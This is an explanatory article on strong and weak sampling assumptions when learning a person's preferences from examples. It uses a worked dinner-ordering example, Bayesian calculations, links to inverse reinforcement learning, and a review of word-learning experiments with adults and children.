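# Strong and weak sampling assumptions in learning human values from examples

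## What are strong and weak sampling, and why does a value learner have to choose?

Strong sampling and weak sampling are two assumptions a learner can make about where its examples come from. Psychologists introduced them to explain how people learn a word or a category from a few examples, but any computer system that learns what a person wants from examples must also choose between them. Suppose a woman shows her assistant, a program that orders dinner, three vegetarian Indian dishes she liked: chana masala, palak paneer and dal makhani. The assistant has to work out what else she would accept.

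Perhaps she wants only vegetarian Indian food. She may be a vegetarian who would be just as happy with mushroom risotto, or a lover of Indian cooking who would gladly eat lamb rogan josh. Or she may eat anything, and these are just the meals she had this week. The three dishes fit all four answers equally well, but how the assistant came to see them could help it choose between the answers. If she picked three meals at random from everything she likes, it would be quite a coincidence for someone who eats anything to land on three vegetarian Indian ones. If the only takeaway on her street is a vegetarian Indian place, and the assistant asked her about each meal she ate there, all three would be vegetarian Indian whatever else she likes.

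### What a value learner has to go on

A value learner infers what people want from their behaviour, examples or judgements, and then acts on what it infers. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) defined value learners as agents that can learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function (a rule that scores outcomes). The definition also requires the designers to give the agent some idea of what counts as evidence about that function. Doing so partly involves making an assumption about how examples arise.

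The evidence about a person's values always covers less than the learner needs. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but has never had occasion to show it by running away from one. A system that only recorded his behaviour would miss this value, so a value learner has to predict it from what his behaviour does show.

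The learner's evidence comes in several forms. In a demonstration, the learner observes a person doing something, such as cooking dal. A chosen example is one the person picks in order to show it to the learner. In a comparison, the person judges which of two options is better, and in a yes/no label, they judge a single option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, add many more, including pushing a robot away, switching it off, and leaving shoes neatly lined up at the entrance, which suggests that somebody wanted them that way.

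The forms differ here mainly in who decides what the learner sees. The learner or its designers often choose the options for labels and comparisons, so the woman's tastes don't affect which options appear. She at least partly chooses what to demonstrate or offer as an example, so her selection may itself be evidence of her tastes.

### Prior times likelihood

The standard way to reason about this is Bayesian inference. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses, which here are candidate answers to the question of which meals the woman wants. Each has a prior, the probability that the learner gives it before seeing any evidence. Each also has a likelihood, the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

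P(h | x) = P(x | h) P(h) / Σ P(x | h′) P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, x is the evidence, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ on the list. Say the assistant starts by giving 20% to "vegetarian Indian dishes", 20% to "Indian dishes", 30% to "vegetarian dishes" and 30% to "anything". It offers her lamb rogan josh and she says no. If she answers truthfully, a no was impossible under "Indian dishes" and "anything", so both drop to zero. It was certain under the other two, whose probabilities rescale from 20% and 30% to 40% and 60%. Their ratio doesn't change, because her answer was equally likely under both.

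The three meals she liked are a harder case because they rule out none of the hypotheses. Their effect on the learner's beliefs depends on how probable those meals were under each hypothesis. The designer has to specify these probabilities because Bayes' rule does not supply them, and strong and weak sampling are two ways of doing so.

### The two likelihoods

Each hypothesis h has an extension, the set of items that are wanted if h is true. The size of this set is |h|, and N is the total number of items under consideration.

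Strong sampling is the assumption that examples come at random from the extension of the true hypothesis:

P(x | h) = 1/|h| if x is in the extension of h, and 0 otherwise.

Weak sampling is the assumption that items turn up without regard to the hypothesis, and that the person then labels them as wanted or not. For an item that she labels as wanted:

P(x, "wanted" | h) = 1/N if x is in the extension of h, and 0 otherwise.

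*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) defines both in much the same way. Other writers use 1 instead of 1/N, which makes no difference, because a number that is the same for every surviving hypothesis cancels in Bayes' rule. Under weak sampling, the three meals therefore leave the ratio between the probabilities of "vegetarian Indian dishes" and "anything" unchanged. Under strong sampling, the narrower hypothesis becomes more probable relative to the broader one with every example that fits both, which is known as the size principle.

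Under weak sampling, three yeses out of three support every hypothesis that includes those dishes equally, even though a broad hypothesis such as "anything" makes a yes more likely. If dishes turn up at random, the chance that the next one gets a yes is |h|/N, which is higher for broad hypotheses. Given a yes, the chance that the dish was this particular one is 1/|h|, which is higher for narrow hypotheses. Their product is 1/N, which doesn't depend on |h|. Strong sampling keeps only the second factor, because it assumes the person draws from the things she likes, so a yes is certain.

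The strong formula assumes both that the examples depend on what the person wants and that she is equally likely to show any of the things she wants. Navarro, Dry and Lee point out in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* that the simple formulas rest on both assumptions. Only the first is essential to strong sampling. If the woman eats dal four nights a week, her examples will lean towards dal, but they can still come from her preferences.

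Real cases often don't fit either definition neatly. Navarro and colleagues imagine someone learning how strong beer is. This person's first four beers are two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all between 4.5% and 4.6% alcohol. If these were four independent draws from the world's beers, they would be good evidence that all beer lies between 4% and 5%. But all four are Australian, similar bars serve them, and two are the same product, so a sensible drinker would not be astonished by a Belgian Duvel at 8.5%. Navarro and colleagues therefore treat strong and weak sampling as the ends of a continuum, where a learner can count some examples as real draws from the category and others as adding nothing.

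Another assumption, pedagogical sampling, is that a person chooses examples to lead the learner to the true hypothesis. Someone explaining "bird" would therefore mention a robin before an emu.

A designer can't avoid making an assumption by choosing weak sampling. Leaving the ratio between two hypotheses unchanged amounts to claiming that the woman's choice of what to show had nothing to do with what she wants.

 

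Many theories of learning make an unstated assumption about how the examples were generated. Shafto and colleagues observe that most models of category learning include no account of how the data arose and implicitly treat the examples as a fairly uninformative random sample. Navarro and colleagues extend the point beyond Bayesian models. In a neural network, they argue, the assumption is built into the rule for adjusting the network after each example.

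Either assumption can lead the assistant to infer the wrong preference. Under strong sampling, it will soon order only vegetarian Indian food, which is monotonous if the woman eats anything. The assistant has then overfitted, meaning it has inferred a preference narrower than hers. Under weak sampling, it may keep treating lamb as an option. If she is a vegetarian, it has underfitted by inferring a preference broader than hers.

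### Where the distinction came from

The psychologist Roger Shepard published the theory behind this work in 1987. He sought to explain why people and animals generalise from one stimulus to similar ones, and why they do so less readily, in a roughly exponential decline, as the stimuli grow less alike. Shepard and Kannappan (1990) summarise his answer in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. The learner assumes the stimulus lies in a "consequential" region, a set of things that share the same consequence, but doesn't know the region's location, size or shape. Nearby stimuli are more likely to fall inside the same region, so the learner generalises to them more readily.

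Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, took up the theory in work from 1998 to 2000 and changed its likelihood. *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* called the earlier approach "weak Bayes" because it let examples arise by any process independent of the concept, and noted that machine-learning researchers had arrived at the same approach separately. Tenenbaum's own model assumed that examples were a random sample from the concept. He thought the older assumption was natural where the learner, or a random process, picks objects for a teacher to label, but a poor fit where a teacher deliberately provides positive examples. *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* applied the same contrast to number concepts such as "powers of two", comparing a likelihood that depends on the hypothesis's size with one that depends only on whether the hypothesis fits the examples. In 2001 Tenenbaum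 and Thomas Griffiths called the two assumptions strong and weak sampling, the names still in use.

### Generalising and choosing

All of this history concerns how people learn from examples, including how far they extend a category after seeing a few instances of it. A value learner needs to know how people choose examples when they show somebody what they want, because that determines the likelihood. Here, the assistant needs the probability that this woman would show these three meals, given her tastes.

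Most experiments test how people generalise from examples. In Tenenbaum's study, six people saw dots on a screen and guessed the rectangle they came from, under a cover story about healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol. The instructions said that the dots were randomly chosen examples from the rectangle. Such an experiment can show what people infer once they believe in strong sampling, but not whether people choose examples that way, since a computer chose the dots. Shafto and colleagues remarked in 2014 that relatively little research had examined which examples people choose when they teach a concept. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023), in *Inferring the truth from deception*, still describe much of the work on sampling assumptions as work on how people reason from samples.

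The confusion matters because copying human generalisation into a machine seems like a natural plan. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) worried about training data that show happy people and suffering people but no lifelike puppets that mimic happiness, so that the system never learns that the difference between people and puppets counts. As one remedy, he suggested studying how humans learn concepts from sparse data, and he pointed to work by Tenenbaum and colleagues. That research may well help with choosing hypotheses and their prior probabilities, but it helps with the likelihood only if the people who supply the examples choose them the way human learners expect.

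How people generalise from examples is indirectly connected to how they choose examples for others. People may generalise as they do because those around them usually choose examples from the category in question, and a woman who expects her listener to generalise narrowly has a reason to include a risotto among her examples. But inferring how people choose examples from how they generalise needs separate evidence about which examples they show.

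### The same issue under other names

Researchers who build value learners rarely use the terms "strong sampling" and "weak sampling". Their best-known version of the problem is inverse reinforcement learning, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as inferring a reward function from expert demonstrations. A reward function assigns each behaviour a number for how good it is. In this literature, the sampling question appears as a choice of likelihood, choice set, or human model.

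The choice set is the set of options the learner assumes the person chose from. In a comparison, the set is explicit because both options are shown. For a demonstration, Jeon and colleagues explain, the learner assumes that the person implicitly chose among all the behaviours she could have demonstrated. They warn that a learner may get an implicit set wrong and so infer a worse reward function. The takeaway on the woman's street is an example. If the assistant assumes she chose from every kitchen in the city, it will infer a great deal about her tastes from her three meals, but if she chose from one vegetarian Indian menu, those meals are very weak evidence about whether she would eat lamb.

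In value learning, the counterpart of the hypothesis that she eats anything is a reward of zero for everything. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that this reward is always a solution to the inverse problem, since it makes no behaviour better than any other. A learner that checks only for consistency can never rule it out, just as a learner that assumes weak sampling never counts three vegetarian meals as evidence against "she eats anything".

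A human model describes how a person's wants turn into behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explains that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes the demonstrator is approximately optimal, although people systematically depart from optimal behaviour. Some such assumption is hard to avoid, because without one the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues a reward and a person who wants the opposite reward but acts to get as little of it as possible. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) distinguishes two assumptions a designer can make, either that the reward function belongs to a known class or that the demonstrator does.

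The usual human model also doesn't account for people acting in order to show what they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* objects that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act on their reward directly, even when that is an inefficient way to communicate. For example, telling a system that you want coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making it at eight for several days while the system watches. A learner with that model would assume the woman ate the three dinners because she wanted them, even if she had chosen them as examples.

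## How does the assumption change what is inferred from the same examples?

Each time the woman shows the assistant another dish, the assistant multiplies in another likelihood. If she picks each dish independently, the probability of n examples X under strong sampling is

P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ if every example is in the extension of h, and 0 otherwise.

Under weak sampling it is

P(X | h) = (1/N)ⁿ if every example is in the extension of h, and 0 otherwise.

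The weak likelihood still cancels in Bayes' rule, however many examples there are. A dish she wants can therefore change the assistant's beliefs only by eliminating the hypotheses that exclude it. If she shows a lamb curry, the probability of every vegetarian hypothesis drops to zero. If she shows dal makhani and all the remaining hypotheses include it, the assistant's beliefs stay the same, and a hundred more vegetarian Indian meals wouldn't change them.

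Under strong sampling, the examples also change the balance between the survivors. For two hypotheses that both fit,

P(h₁ | X) / P(h₂ | X) = (|h₂| / |h₁|)ⁿ × P(h₁) / P(h₂).

If h₁ is half the size of h₂, each example doubles the odds in favour of h₁, and ten examples multiply them by 1,024. The size principle's support for smaller hypotheses therefore grows exponentially with the number of examples. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "suspicious coincidence" for examples that all fall in a small category, such as Austin, Dallas and Houston in a supposedly random list of US cities.

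### Three dinners in numbers

Suppose there are 100 dishes the woman could want, and the assistant considers three hypotheses. "Vegetarian Indian" covers 10 dishes, "vegetarian" covers 40, including those 10, and "anything" covers all 100. The assistant starts by giving these hypotheses probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It then sees chana masala, palak paneer and dal makhani.

| Hypothesis | Dishes | Prior | Strong likelihood | Strong posterior | Weak posterior |
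|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian Indian | 10 | 0.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.975 | 0.2 |
| Vegetarian | 40 | 0.3 | 1 in 64,000 | 0.023 | 0.3 |
| Anything | 100 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

Under weak sampling, the posterior (the probability after the evidence) equals the prior. Under strong sampling, the hypothesis that was least likely at the start ends up 400 times as probable as "anything", which was the most likely at the start.

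A single example provides much less certainty. After the chana masala alone, the posteriors under strong sampling are 0.62 for "vegetarian Indian", 0.23 for "vegetarian" and 0.15 for "anything". The assistant already leans towards "vegetarian Indian", but it would be unwise to rely heavily on that conclusion. Most of the certainty comes from the second and third dishes, each of which again multiplies the odds of "vegetarian Indian" by 4 relative to "vegetarian" and by 10 relative to "anything".

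These formulas apply when the woman can show the same dish twice. If she never repeats a dish, the posterior for the narrow hypothesis is slightly higher still, at 0.980, because each dish shown removes a larger share of a short list than of a long one.

### Averaging over hypotheses

The assistant ultimately needs to know whether to order the mushroom risotto, so it has to turn beliefs about hypotheses into a prediction about a dish. The Bayesian way to do this is hypothesis averaging, which adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include the dish:

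P(y is wanted | X) = Σ P(h | X), summed over every h whose extension contains y.

The risotto is in "vegetarian" and "anything", so after the three dinners the chance that she would welcome it is about 2.5% under strong sampling (0.023 plus 0.002) and 80% under weak sampling (0.3 plus 0.5). Lamb rogan josh is only in "anything", so its chances are 0.2% and 50% respectively. The two assumptions give the same chance only for the other vegetarian Indian dishes, which every hypothesis includes.

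A simpler learner would pick the most probable hypothesis and act as if it were true. After one dish, a strong-sampling assistant that did this would rule out the risotto, although averaging over the hypotheses gives it a 38% chance of being welcome. A weak-sampling assistant would choose "anything" and treat lamb as certainly welcome, although the chance of that is at most 50%.

Averaging also shows how generalisation narrows under strong sampling. The risotto's chance falls from 80% before any examples to 38% after one, 11% after two and 2.5% after three. Under weak sampling it stays at 80%. The additional dinners contain no new kind of dish, so a strong-sampling learner is responding to the continued absence of other kinds. A single counterexample can reverse this narrowing. If the fourth dish she shows is the risotto, "vegetarian Indian" becomes impossible and the probability of "vegetarian"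 rises from 2% to 96%.

Under strong sampling, the variety of the examples matters as well as their number. Suppose the assistant is learning how hot she likes her food, on a scale from 0 to 100, and her three dishes span 40 to 50. A range 10 points wider than the tightest one has an eighth of its likelihood, since (10/20)³ = 1/8. If her dishes had spanned 40 points instead, a range 10 points wider would keep about half the likelihood, since (40/50)³ = 0.51. Tenenbaum derived the same pattern for rectangles, where a strong-sampling learner extends the concept further in the directions in which the examples vary more. Under weak sampling, neither the spread nor the number of examples affects how far beyond them the learner generalises.

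### How fast the narrowing happens

Psychologists often study these effects with Tenenbaum's number game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule, such as "even numbers" or "numbers between 30 and 45". The player sees a few accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept. Given 2, 16 and 4, "powers of two" and "even numbers" both fit, but the range contains only 7 powers of two (counting 1) and 50 even numbers. Under strong sampling, the first example therefore favours "powers of two" by a factor of about 7, and all three together favour it by a factor of about 364. Given 16, 23, 19 and 20, no simple arithmetical rule fits, and the best candidates are overlapping intervals such as 16 to 23 and 15 to 24. Because these intervals are so close in size, averaging over them makes the estimated probability of acceptance fall gradually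 as numbers get further from the examples.

The game can also be used to check whether averaging matters for describing people. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared several models with human answers, using a measure of divergence on which 0 is a perfect match. The full model scored 0.36 with its standard settings, while a version that picked the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging scored 0.60. Replacing the size-based likelihood with one that only checked consistency gave 0.33, so on this data set averaging mattered far more to the match than the size principle did.

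How much strong sampling changes an answer depends on which hypotheses are competing. Navarro and colleagues imagine a learner who knows that Cairns and Singapore are in the tropics and wonders whether Brisbane is too. The learner considers ten possible bands of latitude. Five include both known cities, and four of those five also include Brisbane. With equal priors, weak sampling gives Brisbane an 80% chance, and strong sampling lowers this only to 75%. In the meal example, strong sampling lowered the risotto's chance from the same 80% to 11% after two dishes. The drop is larger there because the smallest menu consistent with the examples leaves out the risotto, while the smallest consistent band of latitude includes Brisbane.

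The size principle can favor hypotheses that are too narrow, so the prior has to counteract it. "Only these three dishes" also fits the woman's dinners, and its likelihood is 1 in 27, or 37 times that of "vegetarian Indian". If the assistant had added it to the list with a prior probability of one in a thousand, the three dinners would have raised it to about 15%. Three more dinners chosen from the same three dishes would raise it to 87%. Tenenbaum gives "all powers of two, except 32 or 4" as a rule that is logically possible but that nobody would entertain. A learner that assumes strong sampling needs to assign such hypotheses low enough priors and notice when repeated examples reflect habit rather than fresh draws.

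### Mixing the two assumptions

Navarro and colleagues' continuum between strong and weak sampling has a simple formula. Let θ (theta) be the probability that any given example is strongly sampled. The likelihood of one example is then

P(x, "wanted" | h, θ) = (1 − θ)/N + θ/|h| if x is in the extension of h, and 0 otherwise.

θ = 1 gives strong sampling and θ = 0 gives weak sampling. At θ = 0.5, the likelihood of each dinner is 0.055 under "vegetarian Indian", 0.0175 under "vegetarian" and 0.01 under "anything". Cubing these, multiplying by the priors and rescaling gives posteriors of 0.940, 0.045 and 0.014, so the risotto has about a 6% chance. The table gives its chance for other values of θ and numbers of vegetarian Indian dinners.

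| θ | 1 dinner | 2 dinners | 3 dinners | 10 dinners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strong) | 38% | 11% | 2.5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 19% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 55% | 41% | 1.4% |
| 0 (weak) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

After three dinners, θ = 0.5 gives an answer much closer to strong sampling than to weak, even though it is halfway between the two assumptions. Navarro and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that a learner with a given θ treats n examples like θn strongly sampled ones. This approximation is quite loose in the meal example, where one and a half strongly sampled dinners would leave the risotto at 21%, but three dinners at θ = 0.5 leave it at 6%. Under strong sampling, the narrow hypothesis gives each dinner ten times the probability that "anything" does, so it keeps a large advantage even when θ = 0.5 reduces that ratio.

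A low θ slows the narrowing but doesn't stop it. The lecture *Strong vs weak sampling* makes the general point that, with enough data, every θ above zero leads to the same narrowing. At θ = 0.1, the assistant needs nine dinners to become as doubtful about the risotto as a fully strong learner is after three. If all nine came from the only takeaway on her street, the assistant would be just as wrong as the strong learner, but after nine dinners instead of three.

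The formula also treats each example as strongly or weakly sampled independently of the others. That suits a woman who sometimes picks a favourite and sometimes eats whatever is in the fridge. If an assistant thinks either all of her examples reflect her tastes or none do, it would need a different mixture, in which the examples also provide evidence about how she chose them.

It is hard to tell from one answer what a learner assumes about sampling. An assistant that assumed weak sampling but started out 97.5% sure of "vegetarian Indian" would give the risotto the same 2.5% chance after three dinners. Navarro and colleagues separate the effect of the prior from that of the sampling assumption by adding examples within the same range and checking whether the learner's generalisations tighten. A prior can make generalisations narrow from the start, but under weak sampling it can't make them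 narrower with each new example of the same kind. Using this method, they found that people's values of θ differ widely.

### What a refusal adds

Under weak sampling, dishes the woman rejects can rule out the broader categories, which her vegetarian Indian dinners can't do. If the assistant offers her the risotto and she truthfully says no, that rules out both "vegetarian" and "anything", leaving only "vegetarian Indian". If she refuses lamb instead, that rules out only "anything", and the probability that she would accept the risotto falls from 80% to 60%. A weak-sampling learner can therefore reach a narrow conclusion, but it has to ask about dishes just outside the narrow category.

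It matters whether she was asked. Suppose she volunteers that she doesn't want lamb rogan josh. Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, extend strong sampling to this case by assuming that the person picks at random from the things outside the extension:

P(x, "not wanted" | h) = 1/(N − |h|) if x is outside the extension of h, and 0 otherwise.

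If she chooses to mention the lamb as a dish she doesn't want, her remark favours larger hypotheses, because someone who rejects few things is more likely to name any particular one of them. She would reject 90 dishes under "vegetarian Indian" and 60 under "vegetarian", so her remark multiplies the odds in favour of "vegetarian" by 1.5. The probability that she wants the risotto is then 69%, compared with 60% if the assistant had picked the lamb and asked her about it.

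Voorspoels and colleagues note that this effect is much weaker than the effect of positive examples when the hypotheses cover only a small part of the world. With 10,000 dishes under consideration, a volunteered dislike would favour "vegetarian" over "vegetarian Indian" by a factor of only 1.003, while a volunteered favourite would still favour "vegetarian Indian" by a factor of 4. Most people dislike or ignore far more things than they want, so a random unwanted item gives little information about the boundary between what they want and what they don't.

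Which kind of example eliminates more hypotheses also depends on the form of the concept. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a study of how models learn concepts from labelled examples in their input, counted how often positive or negative examples were the first to rule out a competing concept. When the true concept joined its conditions with "and", positive examples were the first to eliminate 87.5% to 90.1% of the competitors. When it joined them with "or", negative examples were the first to eliminate 99.3% to 99.8%. A plausible reason is that a dish that counts as "vegetarian and Indian" must meet both conditions, while one that fails "vegetarian or Indian" must fail both, so in each case a single example shows whether each condition is met. But positive examples can never eliminate a broader concept that contains the true one. "Vegetarian" and "anything" are both broader than "vegetarian Indian",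 so the three dinners could not eliminate them.

### Counting only what she could have shown

The calculations so far assume that the woman could have shown any of the 100 dishes. Her availability pool, meaning the items she could have shown and how often each comes up, may be much smaller. Suppose all her dinners come from a takeaway that sells the 10 vegetarian Indian dishes, one mushroom risotto and one lamb rogan josh. She still picks at random from what she likes, so strong sampling is correct. But "vegetarian" now covers only 11 of the dishes she could show, and "anything" covers 12.

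With these sizes, the three dinners give posteriors of 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40. The risotto's chance is 72%, whereas an assistant that counted all 100 dishes would have put it at 2.5%. Three vegetarian Indian dinners are hardly a suspicious coincidence when ten of the menu's twelve dishes fit that description. She would have to show the assistant 43 such dinners to justify as much doubt about the risotto as three from the full list did. If the takeaway dropped its last two dishes, all three hypotheses would have the same size, and the posterior would equal the prior however many dinners she showed, as it does under weak sampling.

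Dishes also differ in how often they come up. If a(x) is the availability of dish x, the strong likelihood becomes

P(x | h) = a(x) / Σ a(x′), summed over every x′ in the extension of h.

The sum replaces |h|. It measures how much the hypothesis covers of what she encounters, so a hundred dishes she almost never sees add very little to the size of "anything".

Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, develop a related idea for samples that pass through a filter. They imagine scientists on an unexplored island who find that twenty small birds all have "plaxium blood". If the scientists had time to test only small birds, the absence of other animals from the sample is no evidence about those animals' blood. If they instead included only animals that had screened positive for plaxium, larger birds and mammals could have appeared, so their absence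 suggests that they lack it. This evidence is weaker for animals that are rare on the island, since they would probably be missing from the sample anyway.

The assistant's own question can filter the examples it receives. If it asks the woman to name some meals she likes and she names three vegetarian Indian ones, the omission of risotto is some evidence that she doesn't like it. If it asks which vegetarian Indian meals she likes, she may name the same three, but her answer is then no evidence about whether she would enjoy anything else.

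## Do children and infants notice how examples were chosen?

A child learning a word faces a problem much like the dinner assistant's. Someone points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep", and the child has to work out whether the word means all animals, all dogs or only Dalmatians. If the next two feps are also Dalmatians, the child should narrow the meaning towards Dalmatians under strong sampling but not under weak sampling.

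In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) tested whether people narrow the meaning in this way. They told 22 university students that a puppet called Mr. Frog spoke another language and wanted help finding things. The students saw one or three photographs labelled with a new word, then chose what else it applied to from a set of 24. The set held two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals, and sixteen vegetables and vehicles. Other trials used peppers and trucks in place of dogs.

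When the students saw one example, such as a Dalmatian, a green pepper or a yellow truck, they chose 76% of the other items from the same everyday category, such as other breeds of dog. After three examples of the same kind, such as three Dalmatians, they chose only 16% of those items. In both cases, they chose other items of the same kind as the examples, such as more Dalmatians, about 95% of the time. When the three examples were different breeds, they chose 91% of the other dogs, so the lack of variety made them cautious.

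Xu and Tenenbaum repeated the experiment with 36 three- and four-year-olds (average age four years and one month), using toys instead of photographs. The children chose 31% of the everyday-category matches after one example and 13% after three. Some may have been reluctant to pick out more than a few toys, so with another 36 children of about the same age, the experimenter held up ten toys in turn and asked whether each was a fep. The experimenter also named the single example three times, so that every child heard the word equally often. These children accepted 40% of the matches after one example and 6% after three, which suggests that they were keeping track of the objects and not just of how often they heard the word.

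The adults generalised much further from one example than the children did, perhaps because their priors included a learned expectation that new words usually name everyday categories. Strong sampling would explain the drop in generalisation between one example and three, which appeared in both groups. Xu and Tenenbaum's Bayesian model reproduces this drop by applying the size principle, treating a category as larger if people rate its members as less alike. *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2015) works through a case in which the model gives a terrier a 71% chance of being a fep after one Labrador is called a fep, and a 12% chance after three are.

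### Does it matter how the examples are shown?

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected that people narrowed the meaning because the three pictures appeared side by side. Someone who compares three green peppers at once can easily spot a small detail they share, such as a dark patch near the stem, and may then reject peppers without it. This explanation doesn't involve any belief about how someone chose the peppers.

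Three experiments tested the idea on 58 adults. There were also two supplementary experiments. The percentages below show how many of the everyday-category matches people chose.

| How the examples appeared | Which trials came first | After one example | After several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three together | Either | 48% | 11% |
| Three, one at a time | Several examples | 31% | 53% |
| Six, one at a time | Several examples | 40% | 52% |
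| Three together (supplementary) | Several examples | 25% | 17% |
| Three together (supplementary) | Several examples | 16% | 11% |

People who saw the pictures together narrowed the meaning much as Xu and Tenenbaum's participants had, but the effect reversed when three pictures appeared one at a time, for a second each. People who saw six pictures in sequence generalised about as broadly as people who saw one, even though six should have made the coincidence far more suspicious. Spencer and colleagues concluded that the timing and position of the examples mattered more than their number.

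The supplementary experiments suggest that trial order, rather than sequential presentation, reduced the gap. Their pictures appeared together, yet the gap still shrank from 38 percentage points to 8 and 4. Spencer and colleagues had put the three-example trials first, as they had in both experiments with sequential pictures, whereas Xu and Tenenbaum's adults had started with the single examples.

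In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) tested the effects of order and timing separately in 12 online experiments with 50 adults each. They measured the narrowing with Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. In the six experiments that began with single examples, d was between 1.10 and 1.43, whether the pictures appeared together or one at a time. In the six that began with three examples, d was close to zero when the pictures appeared together and between −0.18 and −0.43 when they appeared one at a time. They also varied whether the trials used the same word and how they grouped the trials, but neither made a reliable difference.

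Lewis and Frank had therefore reproduced both the original effect and its reversal. They argue that someone who has already seen three green peppers treats the next one as a fourth, and so gives a narrow answer on what was supposed to be the single-example trial. This explains why the gap between one and three examples disappears, but it is hard to reconcile with their finding that people behaved the same with a new word as with the old one. A new word should indicate a new category. Lewis and Frank suspect that people paid little attention to the words, since nothing in the task tested them. They suggest that the reversal occurs because sequential pictures are harder to follow and leave people less certain, but call this account "highly speculative".

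Giving each person only one trial removes the problem of trial order. *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)* (Goldberg, Emberson and Treves, 2015), an unpublished study of 511 adults, used this design. People generalised less from three examples than from one, and seeing the three together or in sequence made no significant difference.

A hundred of these people saw the same picture three times, and they generalised about as narrowly as those who saw three different animals or flowers. This is hard to explain on a Bayesian account, because one dog seen three times is weaker evidence than three separate dogs. Perhaps people thought the repeated picture showed three similar dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum's children could not make that mistake, because they watched the experimenter pick up the same toy each time.

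### What memory and attention can explain

Timing does seem to matter somewhat. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data using only the first block of trials, before earlier trials could affect the answers. People generalised less from three examples than from one, and less when the examples appeared together. The effect of number was more than four times as large in log odds, and neither effect depended on the other. In later blocks, people gave narrow answers whatever they saw.

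Xu and Tenenbaum's model doesn't account for timing, so Caplan proposed one that does. In Caplan's model, a learner notices each feature of an object with a certain strength, and the features that mark an everyday category, such as being shaped like a dog, tend to stand out most. When several objects appear together, each feature's strength adds up across them, up to a fixed maximum. A learner may barely notice a Dalmatian's spots in one picture, but three pictures shown together make the spots a firm part of the word's meaning, so other breeds match it poorly. If the pictures appear one at a time, the learner forms a meaning from the first and revises it only where needed, so the spots count for less.

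A learner of this kind shows the coincidence effect without considering category sizes or how the examples arose. Bayesian psychologists can reply that their theory describes the problem people solve, while Caplan describes the steps by which they solve it. For some purposes both could be right. But if all three Dalmatians came from a kennel that kept no other breed, the feature-adding learner would narrow the meaning just as much, while a learner who paid attention to sampling would narrow it less. So the coincidence effect alone can't establish that people assume strong sampling.

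Jenkins and colleagues found a further problem with the Bayesian model. It implies that children who know more about categories should narrow a word's meaning more sharply after several similar examples, since they can tell "Labrador" from "dog" more clearly. But among three- to five-year-olds, the more knowledgeable children generalised more broadly than both the less knowledgeable ones and adults. The model could not reproduce this even when Jenkins and colleagues based its categories on children's own similarity ratings. This counts against the model's account of how children's knowledge affects their answers. However, the experiments didn't vary how the examples were chosen, so they don't show whether children would notice the difference.

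### Does it matter who picked the examples?

A direct test of sensitivity to sampling must keep the examples the same and change only how they were chosen. Xu and Tenenbaum did this in a second 2007 paper, *Sensitivity to sampling in Bayesian word learning*. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word's meaning picked three objects from the same narrow category. In the other, the teacher picked only the first object, and the learner then chose two more and was told that both were correct.

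The textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* describes a learner's choice of examples as closer to weak sampling than a teacher's. The learner's choices aren't random, since a learner who has seen one blue wug will probably try another blue object. But a learner who doesn't know what "wug" means can't be drawing from the true category. Both the narrow and the broad meaning imply that a second blue object will be a wug, so being told "yes" shouldn't favour either meaning.

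Xu and Tenenbaum tested 14 adults and 24 preschool children, and both groups gave narrower answers when the teacher had picked all the examples. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, calculate effect sizes of 1.49 for the adults and 1.21 for the children. These correspond to odds of a narrow answer about 15 times as high in the teacher condition for adults and 9 times as high for children. With twelve children in each condition, for example, a ninefold difference would mean nine narrow answers in the teacher condition and three in the other. But the samples were very small, and the plausible range for the adults ran from almost no effect to an extremely large one.

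Lewis and Frank then repeated the experiment five times with a total of 1,185 adults. All five effects were in the same direction as the original, but only the last two were statistically significant. The last experiment, with a sample size fixed in advance at 500, found an effect of 0.71. Combining their results with the original ones gave an effect of 0.53, about a third of the original estimate for adults. With an effect of that size, if half of the people who chose their own examples answered narrowly, about 72% of those with a teacher would too.

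Lewis and Frank had to exclude many participants, including everyone in the learner condition who chose an object outside the narrow category. The people who remained in that condition may have been unusually cautious. If so, the exclusions made the two conditions look more alike, and the true effect could be somewhat larger.

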